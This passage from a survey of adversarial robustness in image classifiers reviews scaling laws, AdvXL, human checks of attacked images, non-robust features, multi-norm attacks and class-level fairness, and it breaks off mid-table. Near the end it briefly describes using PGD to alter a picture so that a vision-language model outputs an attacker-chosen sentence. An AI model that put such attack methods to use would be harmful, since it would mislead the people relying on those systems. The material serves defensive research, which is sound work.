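With a perfect generator and unlimited weights and images, L falls to 0.48, which corresponds to 89.8% accuracy, the predicted plateau. Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance at about 90%, based on a small test of their own. They estimate that reaching it would take around 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect data, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 top graphics processors. According to the formula, the network would have nearly 3 trillion weights and train on about 45 trillion images, each 32 pixels wide.

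The formula works a short way beyond the data it was fitted to. The largest run in the main fit used about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, and the record run used almost six times as many. For the record run, the formula predicts 73.6% accuracy under PGD, or about 72.6% under AutoAttack, and the network reached 73.71% under AutoAttack. Extrapolating to 10³⁰ operations goes much further, to four billion times the largest fitted run.

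The estimate is also very sensitive to the target accuracy, because each further gain near a plateau takes far more computation than the last. The formula gives about 10²⁸ operations for 88% and 10³¹ for 89%, and it never reaches 90%. An error of one point in the human score, or in the line that converts loss to accuracy, would change the estimate a thousandfold.

Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a more complex formula that includes the worst images, and it puts the lowest possible loss at 0.52 instead of 0.48. On the same line, a loss of 0.52 corresponds to a plateau of 86.8%, so under this formula no amount of computation would reach 89%. We can't tell from the existing runs which formula is right, because the two differ most in the range where nobody has trained a network.

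The constants also describe only one family of networks, WideResNets, trained with one recipe. A better design could lower any of the three terms. The law is good evidence that scaling up this recipe improves robustness very slowly, but much weaker evidence about the maximum achievable robustness.

### CIFAR-10 results since 2024

A change of design has already beaten the formula. Wu and colleagues kept most of the 2023 recipe and its 50 million synthetic images, but replaced the WideResNet with vision transformers:

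| Network | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller transformer | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Larger transformer | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Smaller transformer | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Larger transformer | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The 74.97% is 1.3 points above the RobustBench leader. The scaling law predicts only about 72% under AutoAttack for a WideResNet of about the same size trained on as many images. The larger transformer was trained on each synthetic image about eight times, so the repetition did not prevent the gain.

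Earlier transformers had done poorly on CIFAR-10, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. In their mixing experiment, a transformer trained only on real photographs reached 56.85%, which supports this explanation. The choice of optimiser also mattered. The smaller transformer reached only 75.06% on clean images with the optimiser that researchers normally use for WideResNets, while switching the WideResNet to the transformer's optimiser made almost no difference.

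Huang and colleagues raised the smaller transformer's score from 71.31% to 72.03% by adding diffusion features, with the same number of images and epochs. They did not try adding these features to the larger transformer.

RobustBench lists neither result. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found in July 2026 that all 98 of RobustBench's robust networks in this setting dated from 2024 or earlier. The paper names a network with MeanSparse as the most robust, at 75.28%, but an adaptive attack lowered that figure. The transformers have no component like MeanSparse, so Wu and colleagues' 74.97% is the better candidate for the current record, though it was measured only with AutoAttack.

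Bunzel mainly studies how much clean accuracy robust networks lose. The ten most robust networks on the leaderboard average 93.65% on clean images, while the best ordinary network reaches 99.50%. Much of that gap comes from comparing different designs. Across the leaderboard, robust networks average 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, but this average includes many older entries. The larger transformer reaches 95.76%, which is 3.7 points below the best ordinary network.

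### ImageNet and AdvXL

Researchers have many more real photographs to draw on for ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues trained on DataComp-1B, about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. With their method, AdvXL, a vision transformer of about one billion weights reached 71.0% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 83.9% clean accuracy. The best earlier robust accuracy in their comparison was 59.6%.

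These images have captions instead of class labels. AdvXL therefore uses the text encoder from a system related to CLIP to turn each caption into a list of numbers. The image network produces a list of the same length for each image. The attack alters each image so that its list matches its own caption's list less well than those of the other captions in the batch, and the image network is trained to restore the match. The text encoder stays fixed.

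Ordinary adversarial training on this many images would take too much computation, so AdvXL divides the work into two stages:

1. **Pre-training** uses small images and a weak attack, for most of the run. The largest network saw 5.12 billion samples at 84 pixels wide, with two attack steps.
2. **Fine-tuning** uses full-sized images and a three-step attack, for a short time. The same network saw 38.4 million samples at 224 pixels and 6.4 million at 336.

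Wang, Li and colleagues tested ways to reduce computation on a smaller transformer trained only on ImageNet. Pre-training at 112 pixels instead of 224 took a quarter of the computation and lowered accuracy under PGD-20 from 54.5% to 52.5%. Using one attack step instead of three in pre-training halved the computation again without lowering accuracy further. Without fine-tuning, accuracy was only 39.3%. The largest run took about 12 times as much computation as the previous best network, and would have taken about 250 times as much without these reductions.

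They then increased the network size, the dataset and the length of training:

| Network | Training images | Samples seen in pre-training | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 256 million | 52.5% |
| Large | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 256 million | 54.7% |
| Huge | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 256 million | 54.9% |
| Large | With ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 256 million | 56.1% |
| Large | With ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 789 million | 58.3% |
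| Huge | With ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 789 million | 60.5% |
| Large | With LAION-400M, 400 million | 2.56 billion | 62.2% |
| Huge | With DataComp-1B, 1.3 billion | 5.12 billion | 68.2% |

Going from the large to the huge network added 0.2 points with 1.3 million images and 2.2 points with 13 million. More varied images helped even when the number of samples stayed the same, adding 1.4 points for the large network. The last two rows change several things at once, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from the number of images. Wang, Li and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau. This doesn't contradict the CIFAR-10 law, because that law also predicts steady gains at this stage and because ImageNet's perturbation limit of 4/255 is half that of CIFAR-10.

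Transformers again gained more from extra data than convolutional networks did. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, scored 1.7 points higher than a transformer when both were trained on ImageNet alone, but 3.7 points lower after both had also been trained on LAION-400M.

AdvXL trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, but its robustness to ℓ2 attacks also improved, as did its robustness to ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes:

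| Attack limit | Best earlier ℓ∞-trained network | AdvXL |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 59.6% | 71.0% |
| ℓ2, 2 | 56.2% | 70.4% |
| ℓ1, 75 | 33.8% | 46.7% |

These figures come from running AutoAttack on 5,000 validation images, so their margin of error is a little over one point, much smaller than the improvements.

RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard does not include AdvXL either. None of the leaderboard's 30 networks in Bunzel's data has a clean accuracy above 81.5%. More recent ImageNet results are for much smaller networks and are far below AdvXL's 71%. Huang and colleagues started from networks that had already learned general image features and added 4 million synthetic images to adversarial training. This raised a ConvNeXt's robust accuracy from 49.40% to 54.34%, and diffusion features raised it further to 56.42%. Synthetic images therefore help on larger photographs too, but nobody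 has yet combined them with training at AdvXL's scale.

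## Why the most robust networks still fail

The top network on RobustBench misclassifies 2,629 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images under attacks of up to 8/255. It gets 632 of them wrong even without an attack, so the attack causes the other 1,997 errors. Since the scaling law predicts that robust accuracy will plateau at about 90%, perhaps some attacked images no longer have a correct label.

### How people classified the same images

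To check, Bartoldson and colleagues showed the 2,629 attacked images to three members of their team and to GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images. Each judge picked one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people later did the same with the unaltered versions.

On average, the people correctly labeled about 64% of the attacked images, and GPT-4 correctly labeled 44%. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges gave its original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network because the picture seemed to show a different object, while the rest showed nothing clearly.

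| | All test images | Without the 727 invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Invalid images therefore explain 28% of the network's failures. On the other 1,902 misclassified images, the average person was right about 83% of the time, so most of the errors still come from the network rather than the images.

The human figures are rough because they come from only three people, all researchers on the project. The estimates also assume that a person would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the network got right, which nobody checked. The attack was designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might have lowered their accuracy more. The 90.46% figure is therefore not a measurement of human robustness, and its closeness to the scaling law's plateau may be a coincidence.

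Some of the 727 images may have been unclear even before the attack, since the people also misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered versions. The 79.49% is probably a little too high, because Bartoldson and colleagues looked for invalid images only among the network's failures, and removing failures can only raise the score.

### The ball as a definition of "the same image"

The standard test assumes that every image in the ε-ball has the same label as the original. The human test is evidence that this is false for some CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes similar cases on CIFAR-100. Within the same limit, an attack changed a picture of a house so that most people saw a road, and a picture of the sea so that they saw a mountain.

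Images that also fool people are much easier to find by attacking a robust network than an ordinary one. An ordinary network changes its answer in response to patterns that look like noise, so an attack can succeed without altering what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which attacks on ordinary networks fooled people only when they had very little time to look. A robust network resists most noise-like patterns, so an attack has to change the edges, textures and colours that people also use to recognise what they see. As networks become more robust, a growing share of their measured failures may therefore be images that people would misread too.

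This makes the maximum score on the benchmark lower than 100%. A network that classified images exactly as people do would assign a deceptive image to its new class, and the benchmark would count that as an error. Removing invalid images from the test helps, but the attack produces different images for each network, so a single list of images to remove would not work for all of them.

Attacks used in training can also change what an image appears to show. In one example from Bartoldson and colleagues, the ten-step training attack turned an image of a horse into one that could pass for a dog, but the network was still trained to classify it as a horse. This is an extreme case of the label noise that Dong and colleagues blamed for robust overfitting.

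### Non-robust features

Invalid images don't explain why networks respond to changes that people ignore. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many of these changes alter patterns that do help predict the label.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

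average of y·f(x) > 0

and robustly useful if it stays useful under the worst allowed change:

average of min { y·f(x′) : x′ in the ball around x } > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. The 10,000 weak features in the earlier cats-and-dogs example are non-robust, because the attack can make each of them favour the wrong class.

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

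1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Pick a wrong class for each training image, and alter the image slightly until the network assigns it to that class.
3. Label the altered image with the wrong class.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The second network reached 63.3% accuracy on real photographs when the wrong classes were random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. It should have learned nothing useful for real photographs if the alterations only exploited quirks of the first network. In another version of the experiment, all images of a given class got the same wrong label, so every dog might be labelled "frog". The new network scored 43.7%, whereas a network that had learned from the visible animals would call test dogs frogs and score close to zero.

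The result also helps explain why adversarial examples often fool several networks. Networks trained on similar photographs learn similar patterns. Across five network designs, those that learned more from the relabelled images were also easier to fool with adversarial examples made for the original network.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they took an unrelated picture and altered it to produce the same internal features in a robust network as the original image. Ordinary training on these rebuilt images gave a network some robustness. This second result has held up less well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* with ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255 and found only about 12% accuracy under AutoAttack.

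### Replies to the relabelling experiment

The attack might also have slightly strengthened visible features of the new class. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* with a linear classifier restricted to ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the randomly relabelled images, so some of the 63.3% may come from robust features. With fixed relabelling it scored 6.81%, worse than guessing, which makes the 43.7% result the stronger evidence.

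*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels on unaltered images. Wallace trained a network briefly, used it to label the CIFAR-10 training set, and kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong. A new network trained on these mistakes reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. On this view, the labels pass on what the first network has learned, and adversarial changes are just one way to produce such labels. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replied that this supports the original researchers' claim, because what passes from one network to the other must be useful features.

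In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) described adversarial examples from which a network learns nothing useful. The attack selects changes that fool one network while ten others still give the right answer. At 8/255, the resulting images fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD images. A network trained on them in the relabelling experiment had 2.5% accuracy on real photographs.

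Nakkiran also produced adversarial examples in data with no fragile patterns. The images are plain black or plain white, with values near −1 or 1, a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. A deep network was robust after one epoch of training, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, it changed its classification of almost every test image after a change of 0.01.

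Engstrom and colleagues accept that such bugs exist but claim that fixing them would not be enough, because networks would still use fragile patterns that improve accuracy. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) likewise distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit these patterns from those that arise from bugs.

The evidence is somewhat weaker for ℓ∞ attacks than for the ℓ2 attacks in the original CIFAR-10 experiment. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed relabelling with ordinary PGD at 8/255, the new network gave the correct label on 23.7% of test images and the label that the relabelling had assigned to the visible object's class on 40.4%. This suggests that it learned something from the fragile patterns, but more from the visible objects.

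Li and colleagues questioned whether these patterns should count as features. They trained networks on images containing only non-robust features, using three methods that need no labels, and then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned. In the worst case, accuracy was 31% of that achieved by training on ordinary images, compared with 79% for robust features. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to training with labels. This narrows the original claim but doesn't refute it, because most robust classifiers are trained with labels.

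Later work has extended the idea. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the relabelling experiment on medical data. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered photographs on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and argues that non-robust features in these photographs mislead the standard networks.

A rival explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. An attacker can then cause a large error in one feature by slightly changing many others that overlap with it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied small networks that store 100 features in 20 units. More overlap made these networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In a real image classifier, they could test only the effect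 of adversarial training, using an indirect measure of overlap. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two explanations: adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store. On synthetic data with non-robust features known in advance, the network dropped exactly those features.

These findings explain why the accuracy of ordinary networks collapses under attack better than they explain why a robust network still makes 1,902 errors. Adversarial training already discourages the use of fragile patterns, and these experiments do not measure how many of them a network still uses afterward.

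### How many dimensions a class fills

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all possible images to which a robust network gives a probability above 90% of belonging to a given class, such as "cat". They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for that class.

To sample the set, they started from random noise, with every value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They then repeatedly changed the image to raise the probability of "cat", clipping values to the valid range, and stopped once that probability passed 90%. They repeated this many times to collect a large number of images that the network classifies as cats.

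Their main measure of dimension is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

When the variance is spread evenly over k directions and is zero in all others, the ratio is k. A second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The more dimensions there are, the closer these two distances tend to be. The second neighbour is more than 10% further away than the first about 83% of the time in two dimensions and about 15% of the time in 20 dimensions. This measure gives only a lower bound for high-dimensional sets, because filling them would take an impossible number of samples.

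| CIFAR-10, one class | Participation ratio | Neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| Standard network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

The images that the standard network classifies as cats vary in almost all of the 3,072 possible dimensions, one for each value in an image, and they look like noise to a person. On ImageNet, the images that a standard network assigned to one class spanned more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, while photographs of one class spanned about 20.

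Salvatore and colleagues propose this as the cause of adversarial examples. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image, so a small change to any photograph can make the network label it "cat". If they are right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy had participation ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, depending on the class, and its samples were unrecognisable. For a network with 71.07%, the ratios for horse, dog and deer were between 80 and 140, and some samples looked like the animals.

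### Correlation and the toy model

The 18 networks show only a correlation, since nobody lowered the dimension directly to see whether robustness improved. Robustness could instead be what lowers the measured dimension. A robust network's output changes slowly as the image changes, so the search must move the image far from the starting noise to reach 90%, and the image may gain some structure along the way. With a standard network, the search can stop almost immediately. Random noise has a participation ratio of 3,072, so samples that have barely changed will have a ratio nearly as high. The measured dimension may therefore largely reflect how sensitive the network is.

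A test on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, fits this reading. Salvatore and colleagues found that the set of images CLIP scored as matching a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as the set for "a photo of a bedroom".

The 90% threshold also affects the comparison because it selects more extreme images for robust networks, which could change the measured dimension. Robust networks typically assign only 60% to 70% confidence to photographs they classify correctly, while standard networks often assign 95% or more. Most real photographs of cats therefore lie outside a robust network's own "cat" set. The search also failed for two combinations of network and class, one of which involved the RobustBench leader.

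To show why dimension could matter, Salvatore and colleagues worked out a toy model. The "cat" set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, centred at a random point among images with D values. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the typical radius. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average after squaring, and nothing in those directions can reduce the gap. The second term is zero if the ellipsoid is wide enough to reach the image in its own directions. With D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that fills every dimension.

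The first term is exact for this model and the second is an approximation. Together they show that, for randomly placed ellipsoids with fixed radii, distances shrink as the number of dimensions grows. However, a network's set may not be an ellipsoid, and reducing its dimension may not make the network robust.

The formula also gives little reason to expect much from reducing the dimension further. With the radii used in the paper, the squared distance is about 470 for d = 250, the level of the most robust networks, and 509 for d = 20, the level of photographs, a gain of only 8%. An attack at 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by a squared distance of at most 3, far less than either figure, yet it still defeats the best networks on about a fifth of the images that they classify correctly without an attack. The attack only has to raise one wrong class above the right one, which doesn't require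 reaching a region of 90% confidence. Whether it can do so depends on the decision boundary close to each photograph, which the dimension of the whole set does not describe.

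## Other kinds of attack, shifted data and uneven protection

Most of the tests so far have matched the training conditions, using ℓ∞ changes of the same size on photographs from the same source. A robust network loses much of its protection when those conditions change. Even under the training conditions, it protects some classes far better than others.

### Three balls in 3,072 dimensions

An ℓ2 attack limits the straight-line distance from the original image, and an ℓ1 attack limits the sum of all the changes. For CIFAR-10, common limits are 128/255 and 2000/255. In units of 1/255, they compare with the usual ℓ∞ limit as follows:

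| Attack limit | Largest change to one value | Change if spread evenly | Share of the ball inside the ℓ∞ ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| ℓ2, 128/255 | 128 | 2.3 | about 20% |
| ℓ1, 2000/255 | 255 | 0.65 | about 99% |

Robustness to ℓ∞ attacks does not guarantee robustness to ℓ1 attacks, even though nearly all of the ℓ1 ball's volume lies inside the ℓ∞ ball. An attacker can choose points in the small part that lies outside, by concentrating the whole ℓ1 limit on seven or eight input values and changing each by up to 32 times what the ℓ∞ limit allows.

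The ℓ∞ ball also extends far beyond the other two. A random point in it is about 1.0 from the image in straight-line distance, which is twice the ℓ2 limit, and the ball's corners are 1.74 away.

A linear classifier shows why this matters. With weights w, the most that each attack can shift the score is

ℓ∞: ε × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

ℓ2: ε × √(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

ℓ1: ε × largest |wᵢ|

Training against ℓ∞ attacks favours relying on a few strong inputs, and an ℓ1 attacker only has to change those few. Training against ℓ1 attacks favours many small weights, which ℓ∞ attacks exploit.

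### When two kinds of robustness exclude each other

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some data no classifier can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. They added an ℓ1 attacker to the earlier cats-and-dogs example. A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands the ℓ∞ attack, but an ℓ1 attacker with a limit of 2 can flip that feature from +1 to −1 and fool the classifier every time. A classifier that averages the 10,000 weak features withstands the ℓ1 attack, because their sum is typically about 300 and a change of 2 hardly matters, but the ℓ∞ attack still defeats it.

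No combination of features protects a classifier against both attacks. The ℓ∞ attacker can make a cat's weak features look like a dog's, and the ℓ1 attacker can make a dog's strong feature look like a cat's. Cats under the ℓ∞ attack then have the same statistics as dogs under the ℓ1 attack, so a classifier that gets more of one right gets more of the other wrong. Its average error over the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than always answering "cat".

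They proved a similar result for ℓ∞ changes and small shifts of the image. If the features form a grid, a shift can hide the strong feature among the noisy ones.

Photographs need not behave like this example, so the researchers also trained networks on CIFAR-10, with limits of 4/255 for ℓ∞ and 2000/255 for ℓ1. They trained on both attacks in two ways, using either the average of the two losses or only the higher one for each image:

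| Training | Average over the two attacks | Attacker picks the better attack for each image |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 44.9% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 60.0% | 53.1% |
| Both, average loss | 62.5% | 59.4% |
| Both, higher loss | 64.1% | 61.1% |

The ℓ∞-trained network had 71.0% accuracy against its own attack, so most of its protection disappeared when the attacker could also use ℓ1. Training on both attacks recovered most of the loss. The ℓ1-trained network reached 66.2% on its own attack, so a single network that matched both specialists could score at most 66.2% in the last column. The best network was five points short of that, although some of the shortfall may be because the two attacks succeed on different images. Both networks trained on two attacks fitted their attacked training images perfectly, so they also had a larger gap between training and test accuracy.

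Results were worse on MNIST, where training on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together gave only about 50% accuracy, although networks trained on each attack separately resist it well. This is partly because ℓ∞ training produces brightness thresholds. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can push a few black pixels over a threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so PGD does not find these changes. The network seemed robust in all three norms when tested with PGD, until Tramèr and Boneh tried attacks that do not use gradients. Training on multi-step attacks can therefore still cause gradient masking.

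### Mixed attacks and cheaper training

An attacker can also combine attacks, for example by using half of each limit. Against a linear classifier, a mixture of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes is no stronger than the better of the two alone, because its effect is a weighted average of theirs. This argument doesn't cover rotation, which doesn't add a fixed pattern to the image. In experiments, mixing ℓ∞ with ℓ1 lowered accuracy less than mixing ℓ∞ with small rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ1 mixture lowered the accuracy of a network trained on both from 61.1% to 58.0%, while the rotation mixture lowered another network's from 65.7% to 56.0%. On MNIST, the rotation mixture lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%.

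Attacking every image in every norm multiplies the computation needed for training by the number of attacks. Later methods try to do better with the same or less computation. Multiple steepest descent runs a single attack that, at each step, tries a move in each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. Stochastic adversarial training picks one attack at random for each image and adds a penalty that keeps predictions similar on clean, attacked and noisy copies. Perceptual adversarial training replaces the norms with LPIPS, a distance between images based on the features another network extracts from them, to try to cover many kinds of subtle change at once.

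### Larger changes and unforeseen ones

Adversarial training may not protect a network against ℓ∞ attacks even slightly larger than those used in training. For a linear classifier, the worst-case margin falls in a straight line as ε grows, with no sudden change at the training limit. But the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues loses accuracy sharply just past its training limit of 0.3, where an attacker can push black pixels over the thresholds. The accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network declines more gradually.

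*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Besides attacks bounded by the three norms and LPIPS, these include small shifts of individual pixels, elastic stretching, colour changes and changes to the image's compressed JPEG form. The ℓ∞ attacks go up to 0.1, about three times the usual training limit.

Some attacks are harder than others for any network, so the benchmark scores each result against a specialist:

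score = 100 × accuracy under the attack / accuracy of a small network trained on that attack

The best average score was 67.76, but the best worst-case score was only 3.30. Every network had less than a thirtieth of the specialist's accuracy under at least one attack. Random guessing, which gives 10% accuracy under any attack, would score at least 10.

The three networks with the best average scores were:

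| Training | Clean | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, with extra photographs | 88.87% | 67.76 |
| ℓ2 only, with 1 million synthetic images | 91.79% | 65.44 |
| ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, no extra images | 81.45% | 63.54 |

Training on extra images helped at least as much as training on more norms, since the ℓ2 network, which had extra images, outscored one trained on all three norms without them. Three other networks had the best worst-case scores, but their clean accuracy was only about 72%. Two were trained with LPIPS attacks, and the third with random changes instead of attacks.

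Elastic attacks, which move pixels around, did the most damage. No network scored above 38.48 against them, and the highest-scoring network was trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, with added synthetic images.

Some changes that improve ℓ∞ robustness did not help here. When Dai and colleagues trained their own networks, the smaller ones generally scored higher than the larger ones, whose robustness seemed more specific to the attacks used in training. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average score but usually left the worst-case score unchanged, and it made networks trained on LPIPS attacks less robust to colour changes and pixel shifts. All these networks were far smaller than the current leading ones. AdvXL, a much larger ImageNet network, became more robust to ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks after training on ℓ∞ attacks alone, so larger networks do not necessarily do worse when the amount of training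 data also increases.

In 2026 Talluri reported that leading CIFAR-10 networks still had a gap of 23.5 percentage points between the average and worst case. Talluri also describes continual robust training, a 2025 follow-up by the MultiRobustBench group that updates a network as new attacks appear while trying to keep its protection against the old ones. The method does not guarantee protection against attacks that the network has not yet been updated to handle.

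### New photographs and natural damage

Deployed networks also receive images that differ from their training data. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked images from 23 shifted versions of the standard datasets, and tried six unforeseen kinds of attack on the ordinary images. Across 706 robust networks, the dataset shifts lowered robustness by an average of 18% for CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, 31% for those trained against ℓ2 attacks, and 24% for ImageNet networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

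Robust accuracy on the original test set still predicted robust accuracy on many of the shifted sets well, and the relationship was nearly linear. Croce and colleagues had found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, but Li and colleagues point out that this finding rested on three shifts and 39 networks of similar design. Because the relationship is nearly linear, a model's leaderboard rank holds up better on shifted data than its score does. Extrapolating the trend also implies that existing methods would remain well short of high robustness on shifted data even if they did much better on the standard test.

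When data shifts without an attacker, the benefit of adversarial training depends on the kind of shift. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains that robustness to ℓ2 attacks provably increases robustness to random noise. Moving the decision boundary further from the inputs lets a network tolerate more noise. No such argument covers changes like fog or an unfamiliar background, which are large in every norm and not random.

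*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared many ImageNet networks on newly collected photographs and video frames. Clean accuracy on the standard test set reliably predicted accuracy on the new photographs, so the study tested whether methods meant to improve robustness, including adversarial training, did better than a network's clean accuracy would predict. Most did not on tests of whether a network keeps its answer across neighbouring video frames. These frames look almost the same to a person, but the camera or the object has moved, which is the kind of change that caused trouble in MultiRobustBench.

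### Thirty-six models under six kinds of change

Larger models and better data may protect against such changes without any attacks in training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models, which had learned from between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They used six kinds of change:

- random shifts in colour, contrast and brightness
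- see-through circles and similar shapes laid over the image
- see-through grids of nested polygons
- objects cut out and placed on artificial backgrounds
- ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and other damage
- ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, embroidery and other artistic versions of the objects

None of these changes uses the model's gradients, so the results say little about worst-case attacks.

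The researchers measured the share of correctly classified images that a model got wrong after the change. This failure rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. Larger models also tend to be trained on more data, and when the researchers fitted both factors together, the drop was only 0.5 points for data and 12.5 for size. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and had a failure rate of 10.3%. Models trained on about 155 times as many images from the web did almost as well.

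The researchers also fine-tuned an older network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet photographs, half of them covered by a faint polygon grid. They call this adversarial fine-tuning, but the grids do not adapt to the network, so it is closer to ordinary data augmentation. Accuracy rose from 26.2% to 87.2% on an easy ten-class test under a grid of a different shape and twice the opacity, compared with an average of 93.3% for six people.

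The improvement carried over to grids of polygons with other numbers of sides, to other spacings and to a 45-degree rotation. A grid of 20-sided polygons fooled the original network on 46.8% of images and the fine-tuned ones on less than 16%. The improvement did not carry over well to new colours. Training on two colour schemes made a third less harmful, but all the fine-tuned networks still did worse on it. As with the norms, the networks became robust to the changes they were trained on and to similar ones.

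### Unequal protection of classes

A single robust accuracy also hides large differences between classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, measured them on a CIFAR-10 network after PGD training:

| Class | Clean | Robust (PGD, 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 93% | 67% |
| Cat | 65% | 17% |

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so a shortage of cat images does not explain the gap between classes. Ordinary training produces a smaller gap in clean accuracy.

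A small example shows how adversarial training can widen the gap in error between classes. Suppose one number separates cars from cats. Cars average −3 with a standard deviation of 1, and cats average +3 with a standard deviation of 2. The cut-off that makes the fewest errors is −0.78, which misclassifies 1.3% of cars and 3.0% of cats. If an attacker can move any input by 1.5 towards the other class, the cut-off that minimises the total error under attack is −0.08, which misclassifies 8% of attacked cars and 21% of attacked cats. On clean inputs, this new cut-off lowers the error for cars, the easier class, to 0.2% but raises it for cats, the harder class, to 6.2%. Xu and colleagues proved a general version of this result for two bell-shaped classes with different spreads.

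Their remedy tracks each class's errors during training. If a class does much worse than average, the method gives it more weight in the loss, trains it with a larger ε, or both. In the example, more weight on cats would move the cut-off back towards the cars, so the model would get more cars wrong. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which mistakes matter, and readers can't judge that from the average accuracy on a leaderboard.

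### Robust image encoders in vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. It usually has an image encoder, often taken from CLIP, that turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model that takes those numbers as input. An attacker who knows the whole model can use PGD to alter the picture so that the language model outputs a sentence the attacker chose.

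Adversarial training of the whole system is expensive, so researchers began with the encoder. An early method, TeCoA, fine-tunes CLIP's encoder on attacked ImageNet photographs so that each one still matches the text for its class. This can change the encoder's output in ways that confuse a language model trained on the original. FARE avoids the problem by using no labels or text. If f₀ is the original encoder and f the new one, it minimises

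max { ‖f(x′) − f₀(x)‖² : x′ in the ball around x }

so the new encoder's output on an attacked image stays close to what the original produced on the clean one. The new encoder can then replace the old one without any retraining of the language model.

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, compare three versions of a small open model, LLaVA-v1.5, on two sets of questions about images, under ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255:

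| Version | Adversarial training | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
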